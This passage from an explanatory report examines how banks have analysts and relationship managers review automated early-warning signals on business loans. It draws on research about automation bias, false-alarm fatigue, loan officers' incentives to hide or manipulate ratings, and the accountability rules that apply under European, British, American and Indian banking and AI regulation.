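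There is little evidence that monitoring staff have an advantage in private information from knowing a borrower for years. In the Credit2B experiment, suppliers departed further from the model for newer customers than for older ones, and the improvement in payments did not differ significantly between the two groups. Suppliers told Costello and her colleagues that they investigate most thoroughly at the start of a relationship. If banks do the same, an analyst's knowledge of a long-standing customer may be out of date when the warning arrives, unless somebody has called the customer recently.

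Monitoring is in one respect easier to study than lending. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a bank can see what happens to a borrower after an analyst dismisses a warning. The borrower's outcome is easiest to interpret when the bank took no action that could have affected it.

Of the studies here, the Credit2B experiment comes closest to monitoring, since suppliers made new credit decisions every month about existing customers. But a worried supplier can stop shipping goods within weeks. A bank that has financed a machine for several years has fewer ways to act on the same information, so an equally good prediction may save it less money.

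### When judgement helped and when it did harm

Chen and her co-authors also measured how the loan officers' contribution to profit varied with soft information, personal ties, pressure and overload. They looked for signs of soft information in the officers' written comments and identified the other three from personnel and timing data. The table shows their results converted to percentage points of the amount lent.

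| Circumstance | Difference in the officers' contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| The officer noted that family members would support the borrower | +0.9 |
| The officer explained a lawsuit involving the borrower | +0.6 |
| The officer noted the firm's position with suppliers and customers | +0.5 |
| The officer made the decision at a peak hour or just before dinner | −0.2 to −0.4 |
| The officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.7 |
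| The borrower had other loans, or the officer didn't know the industry | −0.7 to −1.4 |
| The officer and the borrower came from the same town | −1.1 |

These are associations, and officers may have written more about borrowers who were already safer. But they fit the Credit2B experiment, in which people also did best when they knew something the model didn't and worst when they had a commercial reason to be generous. The third kind of fact in the table would be the most useful to the wholesaler's bank, in this case a note on whether the chain is still buying.

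People without private information improved on the model under narrower conditions. At the microloan company, they needed to have plenty of data, see the AI's reasons and overrule it only when those reasons did not fit the case. During the pandemic, underwriters could react to events that the automated systems had not yet learned from. Where people had no such advantage and were less accurate than the AI, as in the hotel review task, letting them make the final decision usually lowered accuracy.

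The studies' results differ on complicated cases. More information helped the evaluators at the microloan company, but the loan officers in Zhejiang and the car lender's underwriters did worse when cases were more complex. This may be because the microloan evaluators had the AI's reasons to help them interpret the extra data, while the car underwriters worked without the AI. That doesn't explain the result in Zhejiang, where officers read an AI report before every decision and still did worse when the borrower had other loans. A bank should not assume that every case that is hard for the model to predict is suitable for an analyst, but a case is more suitable if the difficulty comes from a missing fact that the analyst has the time and contacts to find out.

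## Why reviewers miss or hold back warnings

An analyst may not look for a missing fact even when she has the time and contacts to find it, and a relationship manager who already knows it may keep quiet. A bank has to treat these as separate problems. Fewer warnings or a better screen could help a tired analyst, who would report the trouble if she noticed it. A relationship manager may understand the trouble but hold back because he fears for his bonus, and a better screen won't make him report it.

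### Accepting what the software suggests

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems a system fails to flag and to act on its bad advice. An analyst might assume a firm is healthy because the system did not flag it, or put a sound firm on the watchlist because the system did.

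The same publication describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a bank lets analysts accept an AI-drafted explanation of a warning with one click but requires them to write a page to reject it, they will probably accept some wrong explanations.

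In an experiment presented at a conference, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. They often overrode the AI, but no more often when its advice was worse, so a high override rate is poor evidence that reviewers are checking carefully. However, discrimination is hard to spot in a single case, so the experiment may understate how well people catch an error that is visible in one borrower's file.

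Other research suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. A credit analyst is an expert doing her own job, so she probably defers less to the system than the average laboratory participant. But if her manager judges her by how fast she clears the queue, her incentives become more like those of the online workers.

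The AI's confidence also affects how accurate reviewers are. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, the researchers explain that this made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. This is a problem for banks because a common design sends the system's low-confidence cases to a person. If analysts react as the radiologists did, seeing an uncertain score will make them less accurate in the cases where the bank wants their independent opinion.

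### Complacency after a run of good output

People also stop checking a system because it is usually right. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reported in June 2026 that bank executives had begun to worry about this habit, called automation complacency. "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks," said Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business, who thinks the risk is greatest with models that seldom make mistakes. The consultant Leigh Coney said experts may be especially vulnerable to polished work, because they have learned to recognise a sound document by its structure and tone. An AI-written summary of a warning can have the structure and tone of a sound document but give the wrong overdraft limit.

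An experiment with people overseeing AI agents suggests that alertness fades quickly after a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some of the agents' tasks contained a silent defect, an error that caused no visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper treats the difference as suggestive.

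Participants were often highly confident just after missing a defect, and seeing the results of earlier rounds did not correct their confidence. A bank therefore learns little by asking analysts whether they are reading carefully. Participants who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task and pause more, so the time an analyst spends on each warning may be a better sign of careful reading. However, analysts who know they are being timed can leave a file open without reading it.

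### False alarms and rare trouble

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long-standing finding that people who watch for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on. How far this applies to early warning depends on what the analyst is watching. In the earlier example, 160 of the 650 firms with a warning are deteriorating, so the bank's analysts see about three real cases a week. These cases are far more common than the one error in 10,000 that worries Hall. Among firms without a warning, only one in 234 is deteriorating. Loss of vigilance is therefore a strong objection to having people scan firms without a warning, or check summaries that are nearly always accurate, but a weaker objection to having them interpret warnings.

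False-alarm fatigue is a greater danger with warnings than automation bias, which makes an analyst accept them too readily. A reviewer who has seen many mistaken warnings stops taking them seriously and dismisses new ones too readily.

Some of this scepticism is reasonable. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates a reviewer's sensitivity from her criterion. Sensitivity is how well she can tell deteriorating firms from healthy ones, and the criterion is how much evidence she wants before she acts. The best criterion depends on how many warnings are false and on what each mistake costs:

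evidence needed = (healthy firms flagged ÷ deteriorating firms flagged) × (cost of needless action ÷ cost of a missed case)

In the example, the warnings include 3.1 healthy firms for every deteriorating one at the higher threshold and 7.7 at the lower threshold. If the costs stay the same, a sensible analyst should want about two and a half times as much evidence at the lower threshold. She will then dismiss more firms that are in trouble, even when she is alert. Fatigue adds to this because she reads less closely and is less able to tell deteriorating firms from healthy ones.

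Together these effects can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive model. Suppose the higher threshold flags 160 deteriorating firms and analysts recognise 90% of them, or 144. The lower threshold flags 190 deteriorating firms, but if the extra false warnings cut the share that analysts recognise to below 76%, they will recognise fewer than 144, despite having more warnings to review.

### What gives a reviewer influence

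An attentive reviewer also needs the freedom and knowledge to disagree. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany, ten of whom worked for lenders. The experts described systems that use fixed rules and show a green, yellow or red light for each application. A yellow light means the system cannot reach a clear recommendation. The loan officer then passes the case to a risk analyst, who can look at further evidence and decide largely independently.

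How much these reviewers affect a decision depends partly on their decision latitude, meaning whether they can reassess the case or are expected to follow the recommendation. It also depends on whether they understand the system. Some employees who worked closely with it called it AI, although managers explained that it only applied rules. Staff who overestimate a system may trust it too much.

Züger and colleagues suggest that reviewers who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may spend longer on a case but be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation.

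Experience helps reviewers work faster, but it can also make them prejudiced. One bank adviser described colleagues in the credit department who turned down a sound customer because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted. The interviews identify plausible influences but don't measure their size, and an experienced analyst may be right about an industry more often than the adviser thinks.

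In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American bank professionals, reported by American Banker, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, and 27% named misaligned incentives. The survey recorded respondents' concerns, not actual failures. The two risks are related because, as Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer pointed out, people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI.

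### Why a relationship manager may hold back bad news

A relationship manager who recommended a loan has a personal reason to hope a warning about it is wrong. If the borrower has lost its largest customer, he may lose business that counts towards his targets, and his superiors may ask why he supported the loan. He also has a reason to wait, because the borrower might find another customer before anyone notices.

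Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, model a loan officer who both arranges a loan and later reports on it. In their model, able officers are better at making sound loans and at noticing when a loan goes wrong. An officer who reports trouble therefore shows that she is alert, but also that a loan she arranged has gone bad.

Suppose that half of all officers are able. An able officer's loans are sound 80% of the time, and a less able officer's only 20%. When a loan is bad, an able officer notices 75% of the time and a less able one 25%. If an officer reports trouble, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that she is able:

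(0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 43%

If an officer says nothing, a bank that expects officers to hide bad news still thinks there is a 50% chance that she is competent, so staying silent is better for her career than reporting bad news.

The calculation changes if another officer will soon take over the borrower. The new officer did not arrange the loan, so he can report trouble without embarrassment, and he has an even chance of noticing it. If the current officer stays silent and he reports the trouble, the bank's estimate of the chance that she is able falls to 20%. If he finds nothing, the estimate rises to 60%. The average is 40%, so she does better to report the trouble herself, which keeps the estimate at 43%.

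### Ratings before and after a change of loan officer

The three economists tested this idea at a multinational bank in Argentina, using records of 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers from 1997 to 2004. Officers rated each firm's risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years. Of the officer-borrower relationships that reached their 34th month, 58% ended within the next three months, so officers could tell when a change was likely.

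To separate an officer's reporting from the firm's actual health, Hertzberg and colleagues compared her rating with the ratings that other banks gave the same firm in the same month. They then measured how well her ratings distinguished firms that would default within a year:

| Time since the officer took over the firm | Extra chance of default for a firm rated 2 instead of 1 |
|---|---|
| End of first year | 20 percentage points |
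| End of second year | 0 |
| End of third year, with rotation close | 28 percentage points |

By the end of the second year, whether an officer rated a borrower 1 or 2 did not help predict default. A separate rating, which a computer calculated from financial statements, repayment history and collateral, did not show this pattern, so it is unlikely that officers had just stopped collecting information. The officers' ratings also became better at predicting default before the three-year mark in cases where the officer ended up staying, so the prospect of a successor was enough to change what officers reported.

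The officers had reason to be careful, because a downgrade could hurt their careers. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. A downgrade in a new officer's first six months did not hurt her career.

This evidence comes from one bank around 2000, and its officers were not responding to automated warnings, but the motive does not depend on the technology. If relationship managers interpret warnings, a bank should be most doubtful when they give reassuring answers about borrowers they have managed for a couple of years and don't expect to hand over soon. The pattern was stronger among officers who had arranged more loans, so a manager who has just inherited a borrower is likely to be more candid about it.

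### Changing the inputs to get a better score

Loan officers can still influence ratings when a bank calculates them from verifiable figures and forbids overrides. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications made between May 2008 and June 2010 to a large European bank with such a system. Loan officers entered each customer's details, and the system rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a fixed cut-off. Officers could not overrule a rejection, but they could change the details and try again. Their bonuses, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on whether borrowers defaulted.

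In one case, an officer entered existing debts of €23,000 for a customer who wanted to borrow €4,000, and the system rejected the application. The officer then raised the income figure slightly and lowered the debt figure to €10,000, and the application passed. He tried €19,000 for the debts, saw that the application would fail, changed the debt figure back to €10,000 and made the loan.

Officers made repeated attempts most often for customers who had narrowly failed. When the bank tightened its cut-off from rating 14 to rating 11 in January 2009, the extra attempts moved to the new cut-off. Among loans that just passed the original cut-off, 12.15% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those with one or two. This difference suggests that officers were doing more than correcting typing errors.

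The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers who were behind on their results manipulated more towards the end of the year.

Early warning systems are less exposed to this because much of their data comes straight from the borrower's account. Berg and colleagues found fewer repeated attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account activity that officers couldn't edit. The relationship manager can still enter an optimistic sales forecast for the wholesaler, or record a lost customer as a seasonal dip. The bank should keep every version of these entries. At the European bank, the official systems stored only the last attempt, and the researchers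 could see the earlier ones only because a little-used risk system had saved them.

### Adding an independent reviewer

A bank can address a conflict of interest by having someone without the conflict review the case. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, found a large benefit from this in 76,372 mortgage applications to a major European bank. The bank paid loan officers for volume, but it gave risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible for defaults. Riskier applications needed a risk manager's approval, and in May 2009 the bank extended this rule to more of them.

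Approval by a risk manager cut default rates by more than half. Among loans just on the safer side of one risk boundary, which loan officers approved alone, 4.36% defaulted within two years. Requiring a risk manager's approval just across the boundary reduced that rate by about 2.8 percentage points. The reduction was no smaller when the loan officer was experienced, which suggests that it came more from the risk managers' different incentives than from greater skill.

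Requiring approval also led to lost business. About 28% of the applications that needed approval became loans, compared with 43% of the others, although the riskier applicants differed in other ways too. An early warning comes after the bank has made the loan, when it can no longer refuse it, so review of the same quality would prevent fewer losses than at the application stage.

In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) examined 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. About three quarters of the ratings needed a credit officer's approval. Loan officers used their discretion to propose higher ratings when they knew that somebody else would check them. Roughly one rating in five was a notch higher than it would have been without the check. Credit officers expected this and marked some ratings down, but they reversed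 only about one in eight of the inflated notches.

Experienced loan officers inflated their answers to questions about the firm's management and prospects rather than openly overriding the rating, and credit officers seldom corrected those answers. Overall, the extra review did not make the ratings more informative. Brown and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those of the mortgage study because loan officers have more discretion and private knowledge in small-business lending. A warning about the wholesaler is closer to the Swiss case, since the relationship manager may be the only person who knows the most important fact.

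### Who should interpret the warning

The relationship manager usually knows the most about the borrower and can get an answer fastest, but he has the most to lose from bad news. If he is the only one interpreting warnings, the bank is relying on the kind of report that became uninformative in Argentina. An independent credit analyst has less reason to hide a problem, but she may not find its cause in the file.

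Both should therefore take part, but it would be better for the analyst to look at the account first and then send the relationship manager a specific question, such as whether the chain has signed an order for this spring. He replies with the document or says that he can't get it, and she decides what the warning means. She should also be free to call the owner herself when the manager's answer is vague. If the manager instead writes an interpretation and the analyst approves it, the bank has copied the Swiss arrangement. He has an incentive to make the story sound better, and she has to guess how much to discount it.

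At 15 minutes for each of the 650 warnings, this takes about 163 hours of the relationship manager's time a year, which costs €13,000 at €80 an hour. For the smallest loans, a bank may reasonably have the analyst ask him only when she cannot explain the account data.

An analyst can be biased too. If her bank blames her for missed defaults but never for driving away a good customer, she will tend to expect the worst. A relationship manager who disagrees with her interpretation should be able to appeal to the head of credit, with his reasons on record, but should not be able to close the warning himself.

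### Rotation and its cost

Rotation gives the relationship manager a reason to report bad news before someone else finds it. Hertzberg and colleagues report in the 2010 version of the Argentine study that rotation also made the bank's lending decisions more responsive to officers' reports. But a new manager has to get to know the borrower, and a manager who is about to leave may stop caring about loans that will still be outstanding after she goes.

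Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, found the second problem at a state-owned bank in India that moved its loan officers about every three years. They studied crop loans, which farmers repay in a single payment after 12 months. Loans that officers made in the last six months of their expected term were 10% more likely to default than their earlier loans. The figure rose to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. The farmers had no financial reports, so the bank could not easily tell whether the old officer had chosen the borrower badly or the new one had failed to collect the payment.

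As their departure approached, the same officers became less willing to lend to farmers with a past default, because a successor could see that default in the records. Rotation seems to improve behaviour that the next person can check and to worsen behaviour that leaves no trace. A small company with regular accounts and a bank statement is closer to the Argentine case. Before a handover, the bank should still require the manager to write down what they know about the owner and the main customers, with any supporting evidence.

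A bank could also leave the relationship manager in place and rotate the analyst. The borrower would keep a familiar contact, and the manager would still expect someone new to review his explanations. None of these studies tested that arrangement, so a bank would have to try it on part of its portfolio first.

### Judging before seeing the score

To limit automation bias, a bank can ask analysts to examine the evidence and write down their view before they see the model's score. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, by behavioralengineer, recommends this and describes it as the cheapest change in a review process that the author helped redesign. That anecdote is only about cost. The radiologists' tendency to shift their judgments towards an uncertain AI's output is a better reason to expect a benefit, although it does not prove that changing the order would fix the problem.

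A further difficulty in early warning is that the analyst reviews a file only because the system flagged it, so she knows there is a warning even if the bank hides the score and the software's explanation. The bank could mix in some unflagged firms, but each extra review would take 45 minutes. She should see the explanation after making her own assessment, because the evaluators at the Asian microloan company made their best decisions when they had the model's explanations. This second look should take only a few minutes unless her assessment conflicts with the model's.

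Planted errors can test attention more directly. Coney suggested in American Banker that companies occasionally insert mistakes into AI output, record whether reviewers catch them and share the results anonymously. Coney also suggested rotating reviews among teams and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic". If alertness fades as fast as it seemed to in *Looks Fine to Me*, a test every few months will do little to keep analysts alert. Inserting one disguised old case every two weeks would take about 20 hours a year, a small addition to the 488 hours the bank already spends. The bank would have to keep these cases out of the real watchlist and the data it uses to retrain the model.

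Checking can also become so thorough that it defeats its purpose. Hall gave the example of loan documents that an AI prepares in three minutes and a person then needs 11 hours to verify. An analyst should check the few figures that could change her decision, such as the overdraft limit and the date of the last large payment, and leave the rest to automated tests.

### Rewarding good reviews

Reminding analysts that they are responsible may achieve little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which telling people that the final decision was theirs did not help. They chose suitable candidates more often when they learned about the AI's error rates and biases, or when they saw ratings on several factors instead of a single score. A bank could, at almost no cost, tell analysts that only a quarter of the system's warnings are correct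 and which kinds of firm produce the most mistakes.

Pay is a stronger tool, but few studies have directly tested paying people for the quality of their reviews. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewarding loan officers for loan quality, and not just for making loans, increased their effort and reduced credit risk. Interpreting warnings is harder to reward because defaults are so rare that a bonus based on one year's results would depend heavily on luck.

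The measure also has to count both missed defaults and false alarms. If the bank penalises only missed defaults, an analyst is safest putting every flagged firm on the watchlist, including 490 healthy ones in the example. If it rewards only a short watchlist, she will dismiss too many warnings. A fairer bonus would depend on a sample of her reviews, graded by a colleague who doesn't know what happened to the borrowers. Grading 50 reviews at 45 minutes each would cost about €3,000 a year. The bank would also have to stop rewarding her for the number of warnings she closes.

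## Who is accountable under banking and AI rules

After a loss, a banking supervisor may ask why the bank ignored a warning, and a borrower may ask why the bank acted on one. Banking rules usually make the bank answer to both, but they differ in whether they also hold a particular person at the bank accountable.

In June the system raises a warning about the parts manufacturer. The relationship manager tells the analyst that the fall in income is seasonal, and the analyst closes the warning without asking for evidence. The firm defaults the following May, owing €200,000.

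The false warning concerns the garden furniture wholesaler, which has won a larger order from its biggest customer. The analyst assumes the customer has left, and in January the credit committee cuts the overdraft limit from €300,000 to €275,000. The wholesaler already owes €273,000, so it can't pay for its last shipment and loses the order.

A supervisor's main job is to keep banks sound, so it will probably care more about the manufacturer's case. One loss of €200,000 won't concern it, but a pattern of carelessly dismissed warnings might. The wholesaler wants an explanation or compensation, but many of the rules that could entitle it to these protect only individuals.

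### European banking rules assign functions

The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) are in force but are not directly binding law. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to comply, and a supervisor that doesn't intend to comply must explain why. Luxembourg's supervisor, the CSSF (2022), has made the guidelines part of its normal practice.

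Most respondents found the draft too prescriptive, according to the EBA's summary (2020). The final wording, reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Early Warning Indicators for Credit Risk*, keeps the draft's rules on who follows up a trigger and who receives watchlist reports. However, each bank still decides which employee does each task.

The analyst closed the warning, so the manufacturer never reached the watchlist, and the senior people who read the watchlist reports would not have seen its name. A banking supervisor could still ask them why the bank's procedure let an analyst close a warning based on assurances from a relationship manager who had sales targets.

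The guidelines give the wholesaler less protection. A bank that contacts a borrower as part of its response should consider the borrower's individual circumstances. A supervisor can raise this with the bank, but the guidelines don't give the wholesaler a right of appeal.

Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model* lists further duties for banks that use automated models to assess creditworthiness and make credit decisions. These banks should understand a model's assumptions and limitations, be able to trace its inputs and outputs, and have procedures for overrides and escalation. A score that only prompts a review may fall outside this part of the guidelines, but a bank that uses the score to cut a credit limit will find it much harder to argue that no credit decision is involved.

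EU law has traditionally held a bank's management body responsible as a group. A 2024 revision of the Capital Requirements Directive also requires each bank to keep a written statement of the individual duties of every executive director, senior manager and head of a key function, together with a map of reporting lines. Member states had until January 2026 to put this into national law. A supervisor can use the statements to find out which executive was in charge of early warning, but the statements do not make that executive liable for a bad loan.

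Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that buys its system from a vendor remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations. It may have a contract claim against the vendor, but it still has to answer the supervisor's questions itself.

### Why the AI Act leaves out loans to companies

The EU's AI Act reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, which include evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. A system that monitors only companies is therefore outside this category. According to the Act's preamble, the category exists because these evaluations can affect people's access to money and to essentials such as housing and electricity, and can lead to discrimination.

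This boundary is easy to apply but somewhat arbitrary. If the café owner from the earlier example trades in her own name, she is a natural person, and a system that scores her ability to repay is probably high-risk. If she runs the same café through a company, a system that scores the company is outside the high-risk category, although she could lose her savings either way. A system that monitors companies could still be high-risk if it scores their owners personally, for example because they have guaranteed the loans.

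The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The bank that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own system has both sets of duties. A bank whose analysts have 18 minutes for each warning and no power to stop a cut would struggle to show that it had met these duties.

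The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act with a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply to credit scoring and the other uses in the same list from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Even then, the Act will not make the analyst personally liable for a mistaken review. Its duties and fines fall on the developer and the bank.

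### When a person merely follows a score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also protects only natural persons, but it already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the bank relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

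A bank might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system proposes. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit information company, gave a lender negative information about a woman the judgment calls OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

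The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with low scores. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit. The GDPR forbids such a decision unless an exception applies, even if the person never objects.

The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give her one. The judgment therefore puts responsibility on the company that produced the score, and it is one of the few rules that apply directly to a vendor. According to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still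 had to decide whether national law provided a valid exception, so SCHUFA had not necessarily broken the law.

Suppose a vendor scores the café owner, who trades in her own name, and the bank cuts her credit limit because it nearly always follows the vendor's scores. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the vendor has probably made an automated decision about her. The position is less clear if the bank calculates the score itself, because the bank can then explain both the score and the cut.

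The bank would still need a genuine human review. Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone routinely apply the system's output. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar test of whether there was meaningful human involvement.

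No approval rate proves that a review was meaningful, but an analyst who approved 98 of 100 proposed cuts, spending a minute on each, would find it very hard to show that she had judged them. If she had called the owners and rejected the cuts that made no sense, the bank would have a much stronger case, especially if her notes recorded what she learned.

The wholesaler can't use any of this, because it is a company.

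### The United Kingdom names a senior manager

British rules go further than EU rules in holding individuals accountable for failures. Under the Senior Managers regime, a bank allocates responsibilities to senior executives, whom the regulators must approve. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulators can take action against the executive in charge of that area, but they must show that the executive failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

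The chief risk officer therefore doesn't automatically answer to the regulator for the loan to the manufacturer, since making a bad loan is not in itself a breach. That changes if the bank's credit monitoring was weak enough to breach a requirement. Suppose monthly reports showed that analysts had 18 minutes for each warning and rarely called anyone. A chief risk officer who responded by hiring staff or reducing the number of warnings would have a good defence. Ignoring the reports, or never asking for any, would be much harder to defend.

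The meaning of "reasonable steps" is still uncertain for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that most of the relevant enforcement cases predate the spread of AI, and reads them as requiring senior managers to think carefully about a new tool's purpose. Another firm, HCR Law, asks whether it is enough for a manager to have a general understanding of a tool. It seems reasonable to expect a chief risk officer to know at least how many deteriorating borrowers an early warning system misses and what analysts do with its warnings. The officer probably doesn't need to understand how XGBoost builds its trees.

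Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority for practical guidance on accountability for AI. But Breeden and Woods (2026) told ministers that most participants in the Bank of England's roundtables with banks and insurers saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. The Mills Review, which the Financial Conduct Authority set up to examine AI in retail finance, leaves the Senior Managers regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. Separate reforms in April 2026 cut some of the regime's paperwork but kept individual accountability at senior levels, as Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* explains.

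In *SS1/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to make the most appropriate senior manager responsible for its whole framework for managing model risk. The expectations cover every model that informs business decisions, including vendor models. They apply only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so many smaller banks are not covered. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England said it planned to build on these principles during the year.

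Different senior managers may be responsible for model risk and for credit. In the manufacturer's case, the model issued a warning eight months before the missed instalment, so the head of credit should answer most of the questions. If a known fault had prevented the warning, the manager for model risk would have more to explain.

A small firm can also seek compensation. If the wholesaler were British, with turnover below £6.5 million and fewer than 50 employees, it could complain about the bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman could order the bank to pay compensation but would not rule on whether the analyst should keep her job.

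Regulators have less direct control over vendors. The Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, but it had designated none by April 2026, according to Breeden's letter. That regime deals with large-scale disruption, so it would not cover a vendor's software misreading one article about a garden centre chain.

### The United States replaced its model guidance

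American banks had followed guidance known as SR 11-7 since 2011, and older accounts still describe it as current. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew their 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

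The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

The guidance covers only part of a modern early warning system. It applies to a machine-learning score but probably not to a fixed rule that flags overdraft use above 80%, because its definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI, so the guidance does not cover a language model that writes the summary at the top of a warning. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for such tools themselves. KPMG (2026) reported that in April the agencies were planning to request information on banks' use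 of AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

Under the guidance, a bank should identify who is responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model, and watch for conflicts of interest between them, but no job title corresponds to the British senior manager. The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing to get it changed. If a validator reports that the model counts an owner's savings as business income and the developers ignore her, the bank has not achieved what the guidance calls "effective challenge", even though she has done her job.

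The agencies also recommend comparing a model's output with what later happened. When a model relies heavily on experts' judgement, the same comparison tests that judgement. A bank should validate and monitor vendor models even if the vendor won't reveal its code.

The wholesaler would get more help from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers business borrowers as well as individuals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, an unfavourable change to one customer's account is normally an "adverse action" that the bank must tell the customer about. A business with annual revenue of more than $1 million can then ask in writing, within 60 days, for a written statement of the reasons, while smaller businesses have stronger rights to notice.

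The reasons must be specific and must be the ones the bank relied on. Saying that the firm's score was too low isn't enough. If the committee cut the limit because it believed the wholesaler's largest customer had left, the bank has to give that reason, even if the software's list of important inputs starts with overdraft use. The wholesaler could then dispute that reason, although Regulation B doesn't oblige the bank to restore the limit.

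Regulation B does not treat a bank's response to a default or late payment on the account as an adverse action. The bank may therefore owe the borrower no explanation if it waits for a missed payment, but it does owe one if it acts on an early warning system's prediction. This seems fair, because a borrower who has missed a payment already knows what went wrong.

### India regulates the handling of warnings

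Indian rules deal with warnings much more directly. In 2015, the central bank told lenders to build early warning systems for accounts above 500 million rupees and to hold staff responsible, according to Business Standard's *RBI directions on fraud in accounts*. The current rules, which the Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued on 31 July, set no minimum size for the accounts a bank must monitor.

The purpose is to detect fraud, so the rules don't treat a lost customer as a problem in itself. But the bank must examine every warning on a loan to decide whether to red-flag the account as suspected fraud. The risk committee of the bank's board approves the indicators and sets a time limit for examining warnings, preferably no more than 30 days. Senior management is responsible for making the system work.

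A warning about the manufacturer on 10 June would therefore need an answer by about 10 July. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a bank to interpret each warning. However, the Reserve Bank does not specify that a person must do the examination, so a bank could argue that software may clear the simplest cases. That would be risky, because an unusual fraud could easily look like an ordinary seasonal dip.

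A red flag starts a longer process:

| Step | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Report to the Reserve Bank's credit database | Within seven days, if the borrower's total exposure is at least 30 million rupees (a little under €300,000) |
| Investigation | An external or internal audit |
| Borrower's reply | At least 21 days to answer a detailed notice before the bank declares a fraud |
| Decision | Normally within 180 days of the first report, in a written order with reasons |

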